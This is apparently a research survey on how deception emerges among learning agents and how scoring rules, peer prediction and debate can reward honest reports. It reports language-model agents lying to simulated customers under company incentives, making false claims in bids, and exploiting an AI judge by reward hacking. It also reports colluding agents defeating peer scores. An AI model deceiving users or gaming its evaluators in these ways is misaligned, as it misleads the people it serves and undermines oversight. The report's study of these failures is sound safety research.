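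Small neural networks showed a similar pattern. Brennan and colleagues trained networks on about 139 cases per situation to predict which action would earn the reward, then moved them to the sandbox. One network kept training on its whole history, a technique called replay. In situations where people never reward the task, its chance of breaking the rule was 12% after 21 sandbox cases per situation. Without replay, the chance passed 97% after fewer than four cases per situation.

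Replay preserves bad habits as well as good ones. When sandbox training came first, the network with replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 generations of human rewards, while the violation rate of the network without replay fell below that level within about 30 generations. A developer who relies on replay therefore has to decide which experience to keep. Brennan and colleagues propose running the same comparison on an open-weight language model, varying the amount of earlier training and whether later training includes replay.

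## When honest reporting survives ordinary rewards

Most training runs score the outcome of an interaction and ignore whether the agents told each other the truth. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, describe how one agent in a chain of cooperating agents can distort its private information to improve its own payoff, leading the agents after it to act on a false report. The work appears to go smoothly, so the outcome may not reveal the lie.

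Methods such as peer prediction and debate reward the reports themselves. In theory, an agent might still report honestly without these methods for any of four reasons: it wants the same outcome as its listener, it would lose more than it gained by sending a false signal, its reward includes part of the listener's payoff, or lying now would make others trust it less later.

### Talk that costs nothing

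Economists call a message cheap talk if it has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, commits the sender to nothing and cannot be verified. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that ordinary language has all three properties, so messages may not mean anything once the agents' incentives diverge.

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much cheap talk can convey. In their standard example, an adviser knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a decider who doesn't know it chooses an action. The decider wants the action to equal the number, while the adviser wants the action to exceed the number by a fixed bias b.

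Suppose b is 0.1. If the decider believed every report, an adviser who saw 0.5 would report 0.6. A decider who expected this would subtract 0.1, and the adviser would then exaggerate more, so precise reports cannot last. Vague reports can last, for example if the adviser says "low" for numbers below 0.3 and "high" for the rest, and the decider responds with the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who sees exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. The adviser prefers the low response below 0.3 and the high one above 0.3, and so never gains by using the wrong word.

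The number of categories n that can survive in this way must satisfy

2n(n − 1)b < 1.

A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven categories, and a bias of 0.1 allows two. Once the bias reaches 0.25, only one category remains, so the message carries no information. Even with no bias, the adviser has no reason to send useful messages if the decider ignores them all, so shared interests make honest reporting possible but don't guarantee it.

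In *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), Noukhovitch and colleagues found a similar decline in learning agents. A sender described a target on a circle to a receiver, which then picked a point. Each agent did better the closer that point was to its own target, and the researchers increased the conflict by moving the two targets apart. Agents with partly opposed interests still learned to communicate through standard training, but they communicated less as the conflict grew. The researchers distinguish this communication from manipulation, in which a message changes what the receiver does but only the sender benefits.

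*Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, found only one study in which agents competed without any common goal. Another review, *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), describes a 2018 experiment in which agents that cared about each other's reward favoured cheap talk and did better than selfish ones.

Honesty depends on whether a sender is in conflict with its own listener, so competition with other agents need not harm communication between teammates. In *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (2020), two teams competed at a task that required the members of each team to exchange information. The competing teams developed a shared language faster than a team working alone, and they handled new cases more accurately.

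### The Sir Philip Sidney game

When interests conflict, the burden of sending a signal can keep it honest. Catteeuw and Manderick trace this idea to economics and biology in *Honesty and deception in populations of selfish, adaptive individuals* (2016). Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a degree can show an employer that a worker is skilled, because less skilled workers find it harder to earn. Two years later, Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's tail is a reliable sign of health because only a fit bird can survive with such a handicap. Alan Grafen later showed in a mathematical model that honest signals of this kind can be evolutionarily stable.

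John Maynard Smith reduced the problem to a small game in 1991. He named it after Sir Philip Sidney, a wounded Elizabethan soldier who is said to have given his water to another casualty. The sender is either needy or healthy, and only the sender knows which. It can stay silent or send a signal that lowers its chance of survival by a fraction c. The receiver then either gives the sender its water or keeps it.

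A receiver that keeps the water is certain to survive, and one that gives it away survives with probability 0.8. Before any signalling cost, a sender that gets the water is also certain to survive. Without it, a healthy sender survives with probability 0.8 and a needy one dies. Each player's payoff is its own chance of survival plus r times the other's, where r is their genetic relatedness. This has the same form as a reward that puts weight λ on others' payoff, so r can be read as λ.

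Take λ = 0.25 and c = 0.18. If a healthy sender falsely signals and gets the water, it survives with probability 0.82, and the receiver's 0.8 adds another 0.2, for a total of 1.02. Staying silent and going without water gives it 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05. The other choices work out in the same way:

| Player and situation | Honest or trusting choice | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Needy sender | Signal: 1.02 | Stay silent: 0.25 |
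| Healthy sender | Stay silent: 1.05 | Signal: 1.02 |
| Receiver that sees a signal | Give: 1.005 | Keep: 1.00 |
| Receiver that sees no signal | Keep: 1.20 | Give: 1.05 |

Neither player gains by changing its strategy alone, so honesty is stable. The signal carries the same penalty for a needy sender as for a liar. It still separates them because water raises a needy sender's chance of survival from 0 to 1, but a healthy sender's by only 0.2.

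At λ = 0.25, honesty is stable only for costs between 0.15 and 0.20. If c drops to 0.10, a healthy sender gets 1.10 by signalling and starts to lie. If c rises to 0.25, even a truthful sender gains so little from the water that the receiver does better to keep it. Below a λ of about 0.236, no cost makes honesty stable. At λ = 0, the receiver never gives anything away, so the sender has no reason to signal.

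A developer could create such a cost by charging agents for each request for scarce computing time. The charge would have to be high enough to deter agents with little need but low enough that agents with urgent work still ask. It would also make honest agents worse off, just as the signal here reduces a truthful sender's chance of survival by 18%.

### What learners do in the game

Agents that start by acting at random may never reach a stable strategy. Catteeuw and Manderick tested this with 100 agents that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each agent kept a running estimate of each action's reward. It chose a random action 1% of the time and otherwise chose the action with the highest estimate. Random pairs played the game, and on average each agent was the sender 10,000 times and the receiver 10,000 times. The survival chances were the same as above, and half of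 the senders were needy.

Honest signalling did not emerge in most of the range where it is stable. Instead, senders usually learned never to signal and receivers learned always to give. At λ = 0.6 and c = 0.2, for example, honest signalling and silent giving are both stable, but silent giving gives both agents more on average (1.48 for the sender and 1.40 for the receiver, compared with 1.34 and 1.38). Once λ exceeds one third, a receiver that knows nothing about the sender does better by giving than by keeping. A high λ can therefore remove the need for reports, so a lack of honest reports among trained agents does not by itself indicate deception.

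Honesty also appeared where it is not stable. At λ = 0.25 and c = 0.1, needy senders almost always signalled, healthy ones bluffed about half the time, and receivers gave in response to about 90% of signals. Catteeuw and Manderick suggest that such a mixture can be an equilibrium, but the payoffs at these rates do not quite support this. A receiver that sees a signal gets about 1.03 by giving and 1.06 by keeping. The learners' noisy estimates may have hidden this small difference.

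Lower λ did not always mean more bluffing. As λ fell from about 0.3 towards 0.2, senders bluffed less, because receivers had become harder to persuade. Just above 0.2, receivers stopped giving and communication ended.

The experiment also shows how a measure of honesty can mislead. When receivers never gave, senders never signalled, yet Catteeuw and Manderick's measure still counted half of the games as honest. In those games the sender was healthy and silent, as an honest sender would be, but the receiver could learn nothing from its silence because needy senders were silent too. A developer should therefore check whether reports change with the facts, as well as counting how many are true.

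Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025), in *Maynard Smith revisited*, are more pessimistic, concluding that the game they studied provides no incentive for honest signalling. They had pairs of Q-learners play 500 rounds under three sets of payoffs, with 1,000 runs for each set. The sender could stay silent, send a weak signal that lowered its payoff by 0.25, or send a strong signal that lowered it by 0.75. Under all three sets of payoffs, senders most often learned to stay silent, in 46% to 83% of runs.

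Their experiment could not test this, because the sender was either always needy or never needy within a run, so a signal had nothing to convey. Maynard Smith's conditions also fail for all three sets of payoffs, however much or little signalling reduces the sender's payoff. In one set, giving is so dangerous that the receiver should refuse even a truthful request. In the other two, λ is so high that the receiver should give without being asked. The results show that learners tend to drop a signal that brings them nothing, which agrees with Catteeuw and Manderick.

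Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also discuss earlier work in which honest signalling was less stable in small populations. As shown above, selection in a small population puts a negative weight on others' payoff, which would partly cancel the positive λ the game depends on.

### Repeated dealings

An agent that will meet the same partner again has more to lose from a lie. Suppose a lie earns g extra points now and being trusted is worth b points in every later round. The partner detects the lie with probability d and then never trusts the agent again. If each round is followed by another with probability δ, honesty pays when

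d · b · δ/(1 − δ) > g.

With g = 5, b = 2 and δ = 0.9, future trust is worth 18 points, so the agent does better by being honest if the partner would catch more than about 28% of lies. At δ = 0.5, future trust is worth only 2 points, and the agent does better by lying even if the partner catches every lie.

If the developer treats every round as a separate training episode, an agent's reward for a lie does not include the trust it loses later, which is equivalent to setting δ to zero. Repetition also doesn't protect against lying when d is close to zero, as with the partner in Piche and colleagues' experiments that accepted false claims about which hand had won.

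Reputation can extend the effect to partners who have never met. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite reinforcement learning experiments in which reputation led agents to give up short-term gains, and a study in which punishment encouraged honest signalling.

### Robots that evolved to signal

Floreano and colleagues (*Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, 2007) varied relatedness and the level of selection. Groups of ten simulated robots had to find food and avoid poison in an arena where the two looked the same from a distance. Each robot could switch on a blue light that the others could see. The researchers scored only foraging and evolved the robots' small neural networks over 500 generations.

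In some runs all the robots in a group were clones, and in others they were unrelated. The researchers selected either individual robots by their own scores or whole groups by their total scores. Useful signals evolved when the robots were clones or when selection acted on groups. Some populations lit up near food and others near poison, and either signal helped the group forage.

Deceptive signalling evolved among unrelated robots that were selected individually. These robots tended to light up away from food, which drew others to the wrong place, and they foraged less well than robots that could not signal. Even so, they usually kept following each other's light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this habit formed in early generations, when robots lit up at random and gathered around food, so there was more light near food.

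In a follow-up by Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, robots competed for limited space around food. They again began by flashing at random, and those already feeding gave away the food's location. Selection favoured robots that flashed less near the food. But the less informative the light became, the less a robot gained by hiding it, so the robots never entirely stopped giving away information.

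The useful signals arose without any reward for accuracy. Clones share a policy, so a signal that helps one robot's neighbours also helps that policy spread. Selecting groups by their total score works like shared reward. A developer can use clones or group selection, but both depend on an agent's signals reaching the same agents that share its success.

### Lies that language models tell before training

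Language models begin with habits learned from human text and earlier training, so a lie told under a new reward may have nothing to do with that reward. A false statement may also be a mistake, so a researcher needs evidence that the model had the correct information before calling it a lie.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) collects this evidence before each conversation. It introduces KnownLieBench, a test in which a model acts as a customer-service agent in one of eight areas, such as airline refunds or debt collection. The model first reads the policy and the customer's record and answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. The test scores the subsequent conversation only if this answer is right. In 48 of the 112 cases, refusing the customer is correct.

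In the main condition, the model receives a private note about the company's interests. In the refund cases, the note calls a cash refund a serious failure on the agent's record and tells the agent to avoid one "by any means available to you in the conversation". The note never mentions lying. In a second condition the model is told to deceive, and in a control it is asked to follow the policy accurately.

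Under the company's incentive, lying rates varied widely among the 18 models. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 never lied, and Claude Opus 4.8 lied in under 2% of conversations, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in 52% to 54%. The average was about 24%, compared with 69% under direct instruction. In the control, no model with reported results exceeded 2.1%, so ordinary mistakes cannot explain most of the false claims.

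The initial question covers only what the customer is owed, so a model might answer it correctly and then invent a fee or deadline. In about a third of the conversations with lies, the agent at some point disclosed the option the customer was owed. No longer counting these conversations as lies lowers the average lie rate from 21.9% to 14.7% for the 15 models with saved conversations.

KnownLieBench also varied how much the simulated customer trusted the agent. Among the 11 models that lied often enough to compare, distrustful customers caught 72% of lies and trusting ones caught 32%, but the models lied in about 38% of conversations either way. This result is not evidence against the reputation argument, because no training had rewarded these models for keeping a customer's trust.

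Ying and colleagues found far more deception in their bidding experiment, before any selection. Two models bid against each other in each of 50 scenarios, and each model's prompt included a private profile of its true costs, skills and deadlines. In one example, the client had $5,000 and needed a website in 14 days. One bidder needed 21 days and the other needed $6,500, so neither could honestly claim to meet both requirements.

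GPT-4o chose the winner, and a separate copy that could see the private profiles checked every statement against them. Even when the prompt told bidders only to highlight their strengths and persuade the client, the six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions.

Ying and colleagues did not test the bidders' knowledge beforehand, but each prompt contained the truth. They later asked three of the models to judge their own statements. When their instructions had not encouraged deception, the models identified all the deceptive statements that the checker had found. This is good evidence that they could recognise the falsehoods, though a model may notice an error on review that it missed while writing.

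### Lies that selection increases

Ying and colleagues compared false claims before and after each model's single rewrite of its strategy. Under the prompt that did not mention deception, the results were:

| Model | Sessions with a false claim, before and after | Turns with a false claim, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 88% and 94% | 52% and 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84% and 92% | 40% and 60% |
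| Kimi-K2 | 88% and 92% | 44% and 56% |
| GPT-5 | 94% and 98% | 64% and 78% |
| Grok-4 | 86% and 90% | 36% and 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% and 96% | 54% and 70% |

The share of sessions with any false claim had little room to rise, so the share of turns with a false claim is more informative. It grew by 12 to 20 percentage points. However, every model learned whether it had won or lost before rewriting its strategy, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the result from the effect of rewriting.

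The starting figures also raise doubts. They are identical to those for sessions with one proposal per bidder, where the two shares should be equal because a session has only one turn. In those sessions, each bidder won at most 10% of the time, although the client was instructed to choose one of them.

In a smaller test with ten scenarios and three models, Ying and colleagues advised some bidders to win honestly because being caught lying would ruin their reputation. With this advice, Gemini won every contract, but Gemini and Kimi averaged more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after reflection without the advice. The false claims were concentrated in fewer turns. The advice did not make these bidders honest, and they faced no actual loss of reputation in later sessions.

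KnownLieBench also tried to change how often a model lied by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on its own conversations, favouring either those that ended as the company wanted or those in which customers got what they were owed. On new cases, the untrained model lied in 51% of conversations. Fine-tuning on the conversations that were good for customers reduced this to 40%, a statistically clear fall, even though the reward depended only on the final action, not on what the model had said. Fine-tuning on those that were good for the company left the rate at 52%.

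Rewarding the company's preferred outcome may have failed to increase lying because the model seldom achieved that outcome. Only 10% of its conversations ended that way, while 49% ended as the customer should have wanted, so training had few successful lies to reinforce. Fifty steps of online reinforcement learning also made no clear difference to lying. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* used small adapters and two random seeds, so longer or stronger training might still increase lying.

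In another version, a judge labelled which conversations contained lies, and the training data came from those labels. This did not clearly change how often the model lied under the company's incentive, but in the control condition its lies succeeded 76% to 77% of the time, up from 41%. The success rate rose whether the labels favoured lying or honesty, so something about fine-tuning on these conversations probably caused the rise. A developer who tracks only how often an agent lies would miss this change.

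*Moloch's Bargain* comes closest to testing selection for persuasion. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each wrote pairs of product pitches, campaign statements or social media posts from a source text. Twenty simulated readers chose the message they preferred, and training reinforced the majority's choice. A second method also trained the model to predict the readers' comments. GPT-4o then compared messages about new products, candidates and events with their source texts. The table gives the percentage that contained false or misleading claims:

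| Model and task | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Also trained on comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

Some large relative increases therefore involve very few messages. The 57% rise in Qwen's misleading sales pitches was from about nine in 1,024 to about 15. Qwen's pitches also barely became more popular, beating the original model's at a rate less than a tenth of a percentage point above chance. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less often false. False claims more than doubled in Qwen's posts, which was the clearest increase.

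The pattern also depended on how the researchers described the simulated readers. When they used age, income and similar traits instead of biographies, misleading sales claims still rose, by 18% on average. False claims in election messages did not change on average, and false claims on social media fell in three of the four combinations of model and training method.

This study did not test whether the models knew their claims were false. The correct information was in the prompt, but a small model may add a plausible detail without detecting that it is absent from the source. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not include that material. Training on audience approval can reinforce such a claim whether it began as a lie or a guess.

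The simulated buyers could not have caught invented claims, because they saw only the competing pitches. *Moloch's Bargain* suggests that real users might check claims against outside knowledge and penalise invented ones. A developer could test this by letting half of the simulated buyers read the product description before they choose.

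## Rewarding honest reports directly

A developer who can't rely on ordinary rewards to keep agents honest can reward the report itself, but needs something to compare it with. The best comparison is the truth, if the developer eventually learns it. Otherwise, the developer can use another agent's report or a judge's verdict, but an agent may then earn more by matching the other agent or persuading the judge than by being honest.

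### Proper scoring rules

Suppose an agent believes that a software update has a 70% chance of failing, and the developer will later see whether it does. A reward of 1 minus the size of the agent's error would encourage exaggeration. If the agent reports 70%, it receives 0.7 when the update fails and 0.3 when it works, for an average of 0.58, compared with an average of 0.70 if it reports 100%.

Squaring the error solves this. The quadratic score, which dates from 1950, is

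1 − (y − x)²,

where y is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Reporting 70% now averages 0.79, reporting 90% averages 0.75, and reporting 100% still averages 0.70. An agent that believes p but reports y loses (y − p)² on average, so it does best by reporting exactly what it believes. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. Another is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what actually happened.

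### Prizes for the best forecast

Most forecasting contests rank entrants by a proper score and reward only the leaders, so an honest report may not give an entrant the best chance of winning. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters who think an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which that forecaster considers 20% likely. By reporting more than 90% instead, the first forecaster would win whenever the event happens, which they consider 80% likely.

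Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, showed that a forecaster who wants to beat another should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards zero or one. This can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident, although a reader who knows about the incentive can correct for it. Some contestants respond to the incentive to beat others. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results and told the organisers that the winning entry came from modelling the other competitors' likely submissions as well as the games.

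Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that, contrary to a common belief, including many events in a contest does not make forecasters roughly honest when one is far better than the rest. Suppose the best forecaster knows that each event is 90% likely, while the others know nothing and report 50%. Under the quadratic score, the others average 0.75 whatever happens. The best forecaster beats them by reporting 90% if more than 70% of the events happen, but needs only more than 60% to happen if they report 70%. Hedging in this way lowers their average score from 0.91 to 0.87 but makes them less likely to lose. With at least 32 events, it gives them a better chance of winning than any report close to the truth.

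Monroe and colleagues also found that two forecasters will report close to their beliefs if each thinks it can win and is uncertain enough about the other's reports and the events. These conditions become harder to satisfy as events accumulate, because the better forecaster pulls ahead.

Rewarding forecasters relative to one another need not distort their forecasts, however. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) describes a rule that gives each forecaster its own score minus the average score of the others. The others' scores depend only on their own reports and the outcome of the event, so each forecaster still does best by maximising its own score. Ordinary contests distort forecasts because the prize depends only on who is ahead, not on the margin.

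A training run can create such a contest by accident if it compares the scores of two forecasts of the same event and divides by the scores' standard deviation. As shown earlier, this rewards a forecast only for beating the other. Larger groups may not solve the problem completely, because the standard deviation of a group's scores also varies with the outcome, and Witkowski and colleagues show that dividing scores by a total that varies with the outcome biases forecasts.

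If there can be only one winner, the organiser can keep forecasters honest by holding a lottery. Witkowski and colleagues give each of n forecasters a chance of winning equal to

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

In their two-forecaster example, the one who believes 80% now has a 50.5% chance of winning by reporting honestly and a 49.4% chance by reporting 95%. But the lottery barely favours the better forecaster, whose chance of winning cannot exceed 2/n. If the events are independent, the organiser can instead hold a lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. A developer choosing which agent to copy could use the same procedure.

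### Scoring a report against another agent's

Often the truth remains unknown or becomes known too late to use in training. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, scores a report by how well it predicts another agent's report.

For example, suppose two agents independently inspect the same program, and each privately finds its risk to be high (H) or low (L). An agent that found H expects the other to have found H with probability 0.8. An agent that found L expects this with probability 0.3. The scoring then has three steps:

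1. Each agent reports H or L.
2. The developer turns each report into a forecast of the other agent's report. A report of H becomes an 80% forecast of H, and a report of L becomes a 30% forecast of H.
3. The developer scores the forecast with a form of the quadratic rule, 2p(x) − Σp². Here x is what the other agent reported, p(x) is the probability the forecast gave to that report, and Σp² is the sum of the squares of both probabilities.

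If an agent reports H and its peer does too, it earns 2 × 0.8 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.92. The other scores are:

| Agent's report | Peer reports H | Peer reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| L | 0.02 | 0.82 |

Suppose the peer is honest. An agent that found H averages 0.68 if it reports H (0.8 × 0.92 − 0.2 × 0.28) and 0.18 if it reports L. An agent that found L averages 0.58 if it reports L and 0.08 if it reports H. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, even though nobody checks the program's true risk.

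This depends on the agents sharing the beliefs the developer used in the second step. Under these scores, an agent does better by reporting H whenever it thinks the peer is more than 55% likely to report H. An agent that finds L but considers its peers alarmist might put that chance at 60%. Its expected score is then 0.44 if it lies and 0.34 if it is honest.

More seriously, honesty is not the only equilibrium. If everyone always says H, nobody gains by switching to L. Each agent earns 0.92, which is the highest possible score and more than an honest agent averages with either finding, even though the reports contain no information.

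One remedy, correlated agreement, compares reports on several programs. An agent gains a point for agreeing with its peer about the same program and loses a point if its report on one program matches the peer's report on a different one (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025, *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*). The probabilities in the example imply that agents find H 60% of the time. Two honest agents agree about the same program 76% of the time and match on different programs 52% of the time, so each averages 0.24. Agents that always say H match every time in both comparisons and earn zero. But two agents that always report the opposite of what they find also average 0.24, so the scores do not distinguish honest reports from a consistent code.

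Peer prediction also assumes that an agent wants the highest average score. Zhang and colleagues show that a bonus for passing a threshold can give agents a reason to be dishonest. They discuss a method that gives a score of zero for disagreement and a higher score for agreeing on a rarer answer. With the numbers above, agreeing on H scores 1.67 and agreeing on L scores 2.50. An honest agent averages 1.50, compared with 1.00 for one that always says L. But if the developer rewards only scores of 2.50, the honest agent succeeds 28% of the time, compared with 40% for the one that always says L. Awarding a fixed prize with a probability proportional to the score restores the incentive to be honest, but it makes the reward noisier.

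### Competing on peer scores

Paying forecasters for the difference between their scores preserves the incentive to report honestly when forecasts are scored against the truth. The following calculation, which is original to this report, shows that the same payment can remove that incentive under peer prediction.

Suppose the two agents inspecting the program score each other's reports as above, and each agent's reward is its own score minus the other's. If they report the same thing, both receive zero. If one reports L and the other reports H, the first scores 0.02 and the second −0.28, so the agent that reported L receives 0.30 and the other receives −0.30.

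An agent that found H and reports it receives zero if its peer also found H and −0.30 otherwise, averaging −0.06. If it reports L instead, it averages 0.24. An agent that found L also does best by reporting L, so both agents always report L and their reports contain no information. When an agent that found H lies, it lowers its own score by half a point but lowers its peer's expected score by 0.8, because the peer's forecast now fails.

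Even when rewards are partly opposed, an agent that found H should be honest as long as λ, the weight on the other's score, is above −0.625. A group-average baseline can create hidden competition that takes λ below this threshold. In this example, lying would earn a higher reward than honesty in a group of two (λ = −1), but not in a group of three (λ = −0.5) where the third reward comes from a separate inspection.

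A developer who wants to keep the competition can use a split-pool tournament, in which no agent competes with the agent whose report it is scored against. With four agents, A1 competes with A2 and B1 competes with B2, but the developer scores A1 and B1 against each other's reports and does the same for A2 and B2. A1's reward is its own score minus A2's score, and A1's report cannot affect A2's score. If A1 found H, honesty again earns it half a point more than lying. The developer should base rewards on the difference in scores rather than on rank, since rewarding rank could bring back the distortions seen in forecasting contests.

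Human reviewers face a similar temptation. In an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Oesterheld notes that conference reviewers may mark down papers that compete with their own, and that conferences can avoid this by not assigning them such papers.

### Truthful Self-Play

*Truthful Self-Play* (Ohsawa, 2023) added peer prediction to the training of agents that message each other while acting in a shared environment. It scored each message against another agent's action instead of another agent's report. If agent 1 sends a message and agent 2 then acts, agent 1's score is the logarithm of the probability that the action policy would give to agent 2's action, given only agent 1's message. A message that conveys what agent 1 knows should make the other agents' actions easier to predict.

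Self-play helps satisfy the assumption of shared beliefs because all the agents use the same network, so they turn messages into predictions in the same way. Agents from different companies might draw different predictions from the same message.

Ohsawa subtracts the group's average score from each agent's score, so the extra rewards add up to zero and do not change the group's total reward. Each agent's extra reward therefore depends on how its score compares with the others' scores. An agent cannot lower the others' scores just by misreporting, as in the example with two inspectors, because the others are trying to predict its actions. It might still gain by acting unpredictably or by misleading them into actions that their own messages do not predict. The experiments do not isolate this effect.

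The experiments covered three kinds of task. In predator–prey, agents with limited vision search a grid for a target. In traffic junction, cars that cannot see far must avoid collisions. The third kind used battles and searches from the video game *StarCraft*. Each result below is the average total penalty over three runs of the same communication network, so lower is better:

| Task | Ordinary self-play | Truthful Self-Play |
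|---|---|---|
| Predator–prey, 3 agents | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| Predator–prey, 5 agents | 2.44 | 2.34 |
| Traffic junction, 5 cars | 4.35 | 3.93 |
| Traffic junction, 10 cars | 17.54 | 12.83 |
| Traffic junction, 20 cars | 216.31 | 132.60 |
| *StarCraft* search | 2.28 | 1.36 |
| *StarCraft* combat | 3.82 | 1.72 |

The method did better on every task, but with only three runs each, the differences in the five-predator and five-car tasks are too small to be reliable evidence of an improvement. Ohsawa also measured how often agents sent their true internal state in the three-agent predator–prey task, and reports that the method made the messages more truthful.

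Ohsawa argues that training will reach the best possible outcome if the truthfulness reward has a large enough weight, β. The weighted reward must exceed anything an agent could gain in the task by misleading others, so a developer would need to know roughly how large that gain could be.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), the economists Bergemann, Koh and Morris point out that rewards in training need not cost the developer money and have no upper limit. In one of their models, agents report on each other, and the developer scores those reports with a proper scoring rule to learn each agent's hidden preferences and abilities. The developer then sets a reward that cancels the agent's own motives. In theory this can produce any behaviour the developer wants, but only if agents of different types hold different beliefs about the others. Bergemann and colleagues treat the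 result as a benchmark and suggest looking for methods that depend less on the details of those beliefs.

### Peer prediction with language models

Language models give long written answers, so there is no simple table of scores for each pair of reports. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use another language model, the expert, to calculate the scores. The expert first estimates how likely it is that a second model would write the answer it did. It then reads the first model's answer and makes the estimate again. The first model's score is

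log P(second answer, given the first) − log P(second answer).

If reading the first answer raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. If it lowers the probability to 0.05, the score is −0.69. In the idealised theory, if an expert knows that everyone always gives the same answer, it already expects that answer, so repeating it scores zero. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start with the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher average reward.

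They also prove an approximate version for models with different beliefs, provided there are enough models and experts drawn from the same population. For example, suppose each of the two kinds of variation that the theorem limits can change a probability by a factor of at most 2.7. For a question with four possible answers, it then takes about 1,500 models and as many experts to guarantee with 95% confidence that nobody gains more than 0.1 by lying. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the guarantee does not cover the training experiment, which used four models and one expert.

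In that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Four copies of Llama, one instructed to deceive, then answered questions from a set of about 37,000 covering mathematics, science, law and other subjects. The expert, SmolLM-135M, was about 60 times smaller than Llama. The researchers paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and trained the damaged model on 120,000 such pairs to prefer the higher-scoring answer.

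This restored most of the lost accuracy without using correct answers. It also worked better than asking a model to grade the answers directly, even when the grader had 7 billion parameters. But the researchers chose all the training pairs in advance, so the model had no chance to discover new ways to exploit the score as it learned. The experiment shows that the score can identify useful training examples, but not how well it would hold up under long reinforcement learning.

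The expert's small size may have helped. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror and the model being scored to an informant. A juror who is less able to work out the answer alone depends more on the informant's testimony, so false testimony hurts them more. In the researchers' tests, direct grading did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times larger than the judge, while peer prediction still worked when the model was more than 100 times larger.

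The method could fail with stronger experts. In a test with models of up to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between peer scores and correctness was 0.19 when the expert had half a billion parameters and −0.16 when it had 7 billion. Direct grading by a 7-billion-parameter judge had a correlation of 0.24. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

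The method is also weaker when several agents lie at once. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored below the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored above the honest ones. Results were better with a much smaller expert, and each participant still gained on average by switching to honesty. None of these models had learned to coordinate their lies, so the tests do not show what agents would do if training rewarded them for colluding.

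*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) proposes a related scheme in which several models judge another model's answers. The judges earn reward for agreeing with one another, and the answering model earns reward for satisfying the majority. Because the scheme doesn't check answers against known correct ones, an error shared by the judges would also affect what the answering model learns.

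### Debate

In peer prediction, a developer tries to keep opposed incentives away from honest reporting, whereas debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses them to produce it. Two AI systems argue about an answer before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and whatever one side wins, the other loses. This competition is useful because each side lowers the other's reward mainly by exposing its mistakes. An agent that expects a capable critic therefore has less to gain from a false answer.

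The argument depends on the judge. Suppose one agent proposes a solution, a critic attacks it, and the judge rejects a wrong solution with probability a and a correct one with probability s. A correct solution earns 1 − s on average and a wrong one earns 1 − a, so being correct raises the agent's expected reward by a − s. If the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything, a and s are both 1 and the agent gains nothing by being correct.

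Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this on competition-style mathematics problems. One model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family played both the solver and the critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and solved about two thirds of the problems on its own. It gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six favoured the solver, for example, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

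Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the solver kept its accuracy. The highest accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Rewarding the solver directly for correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

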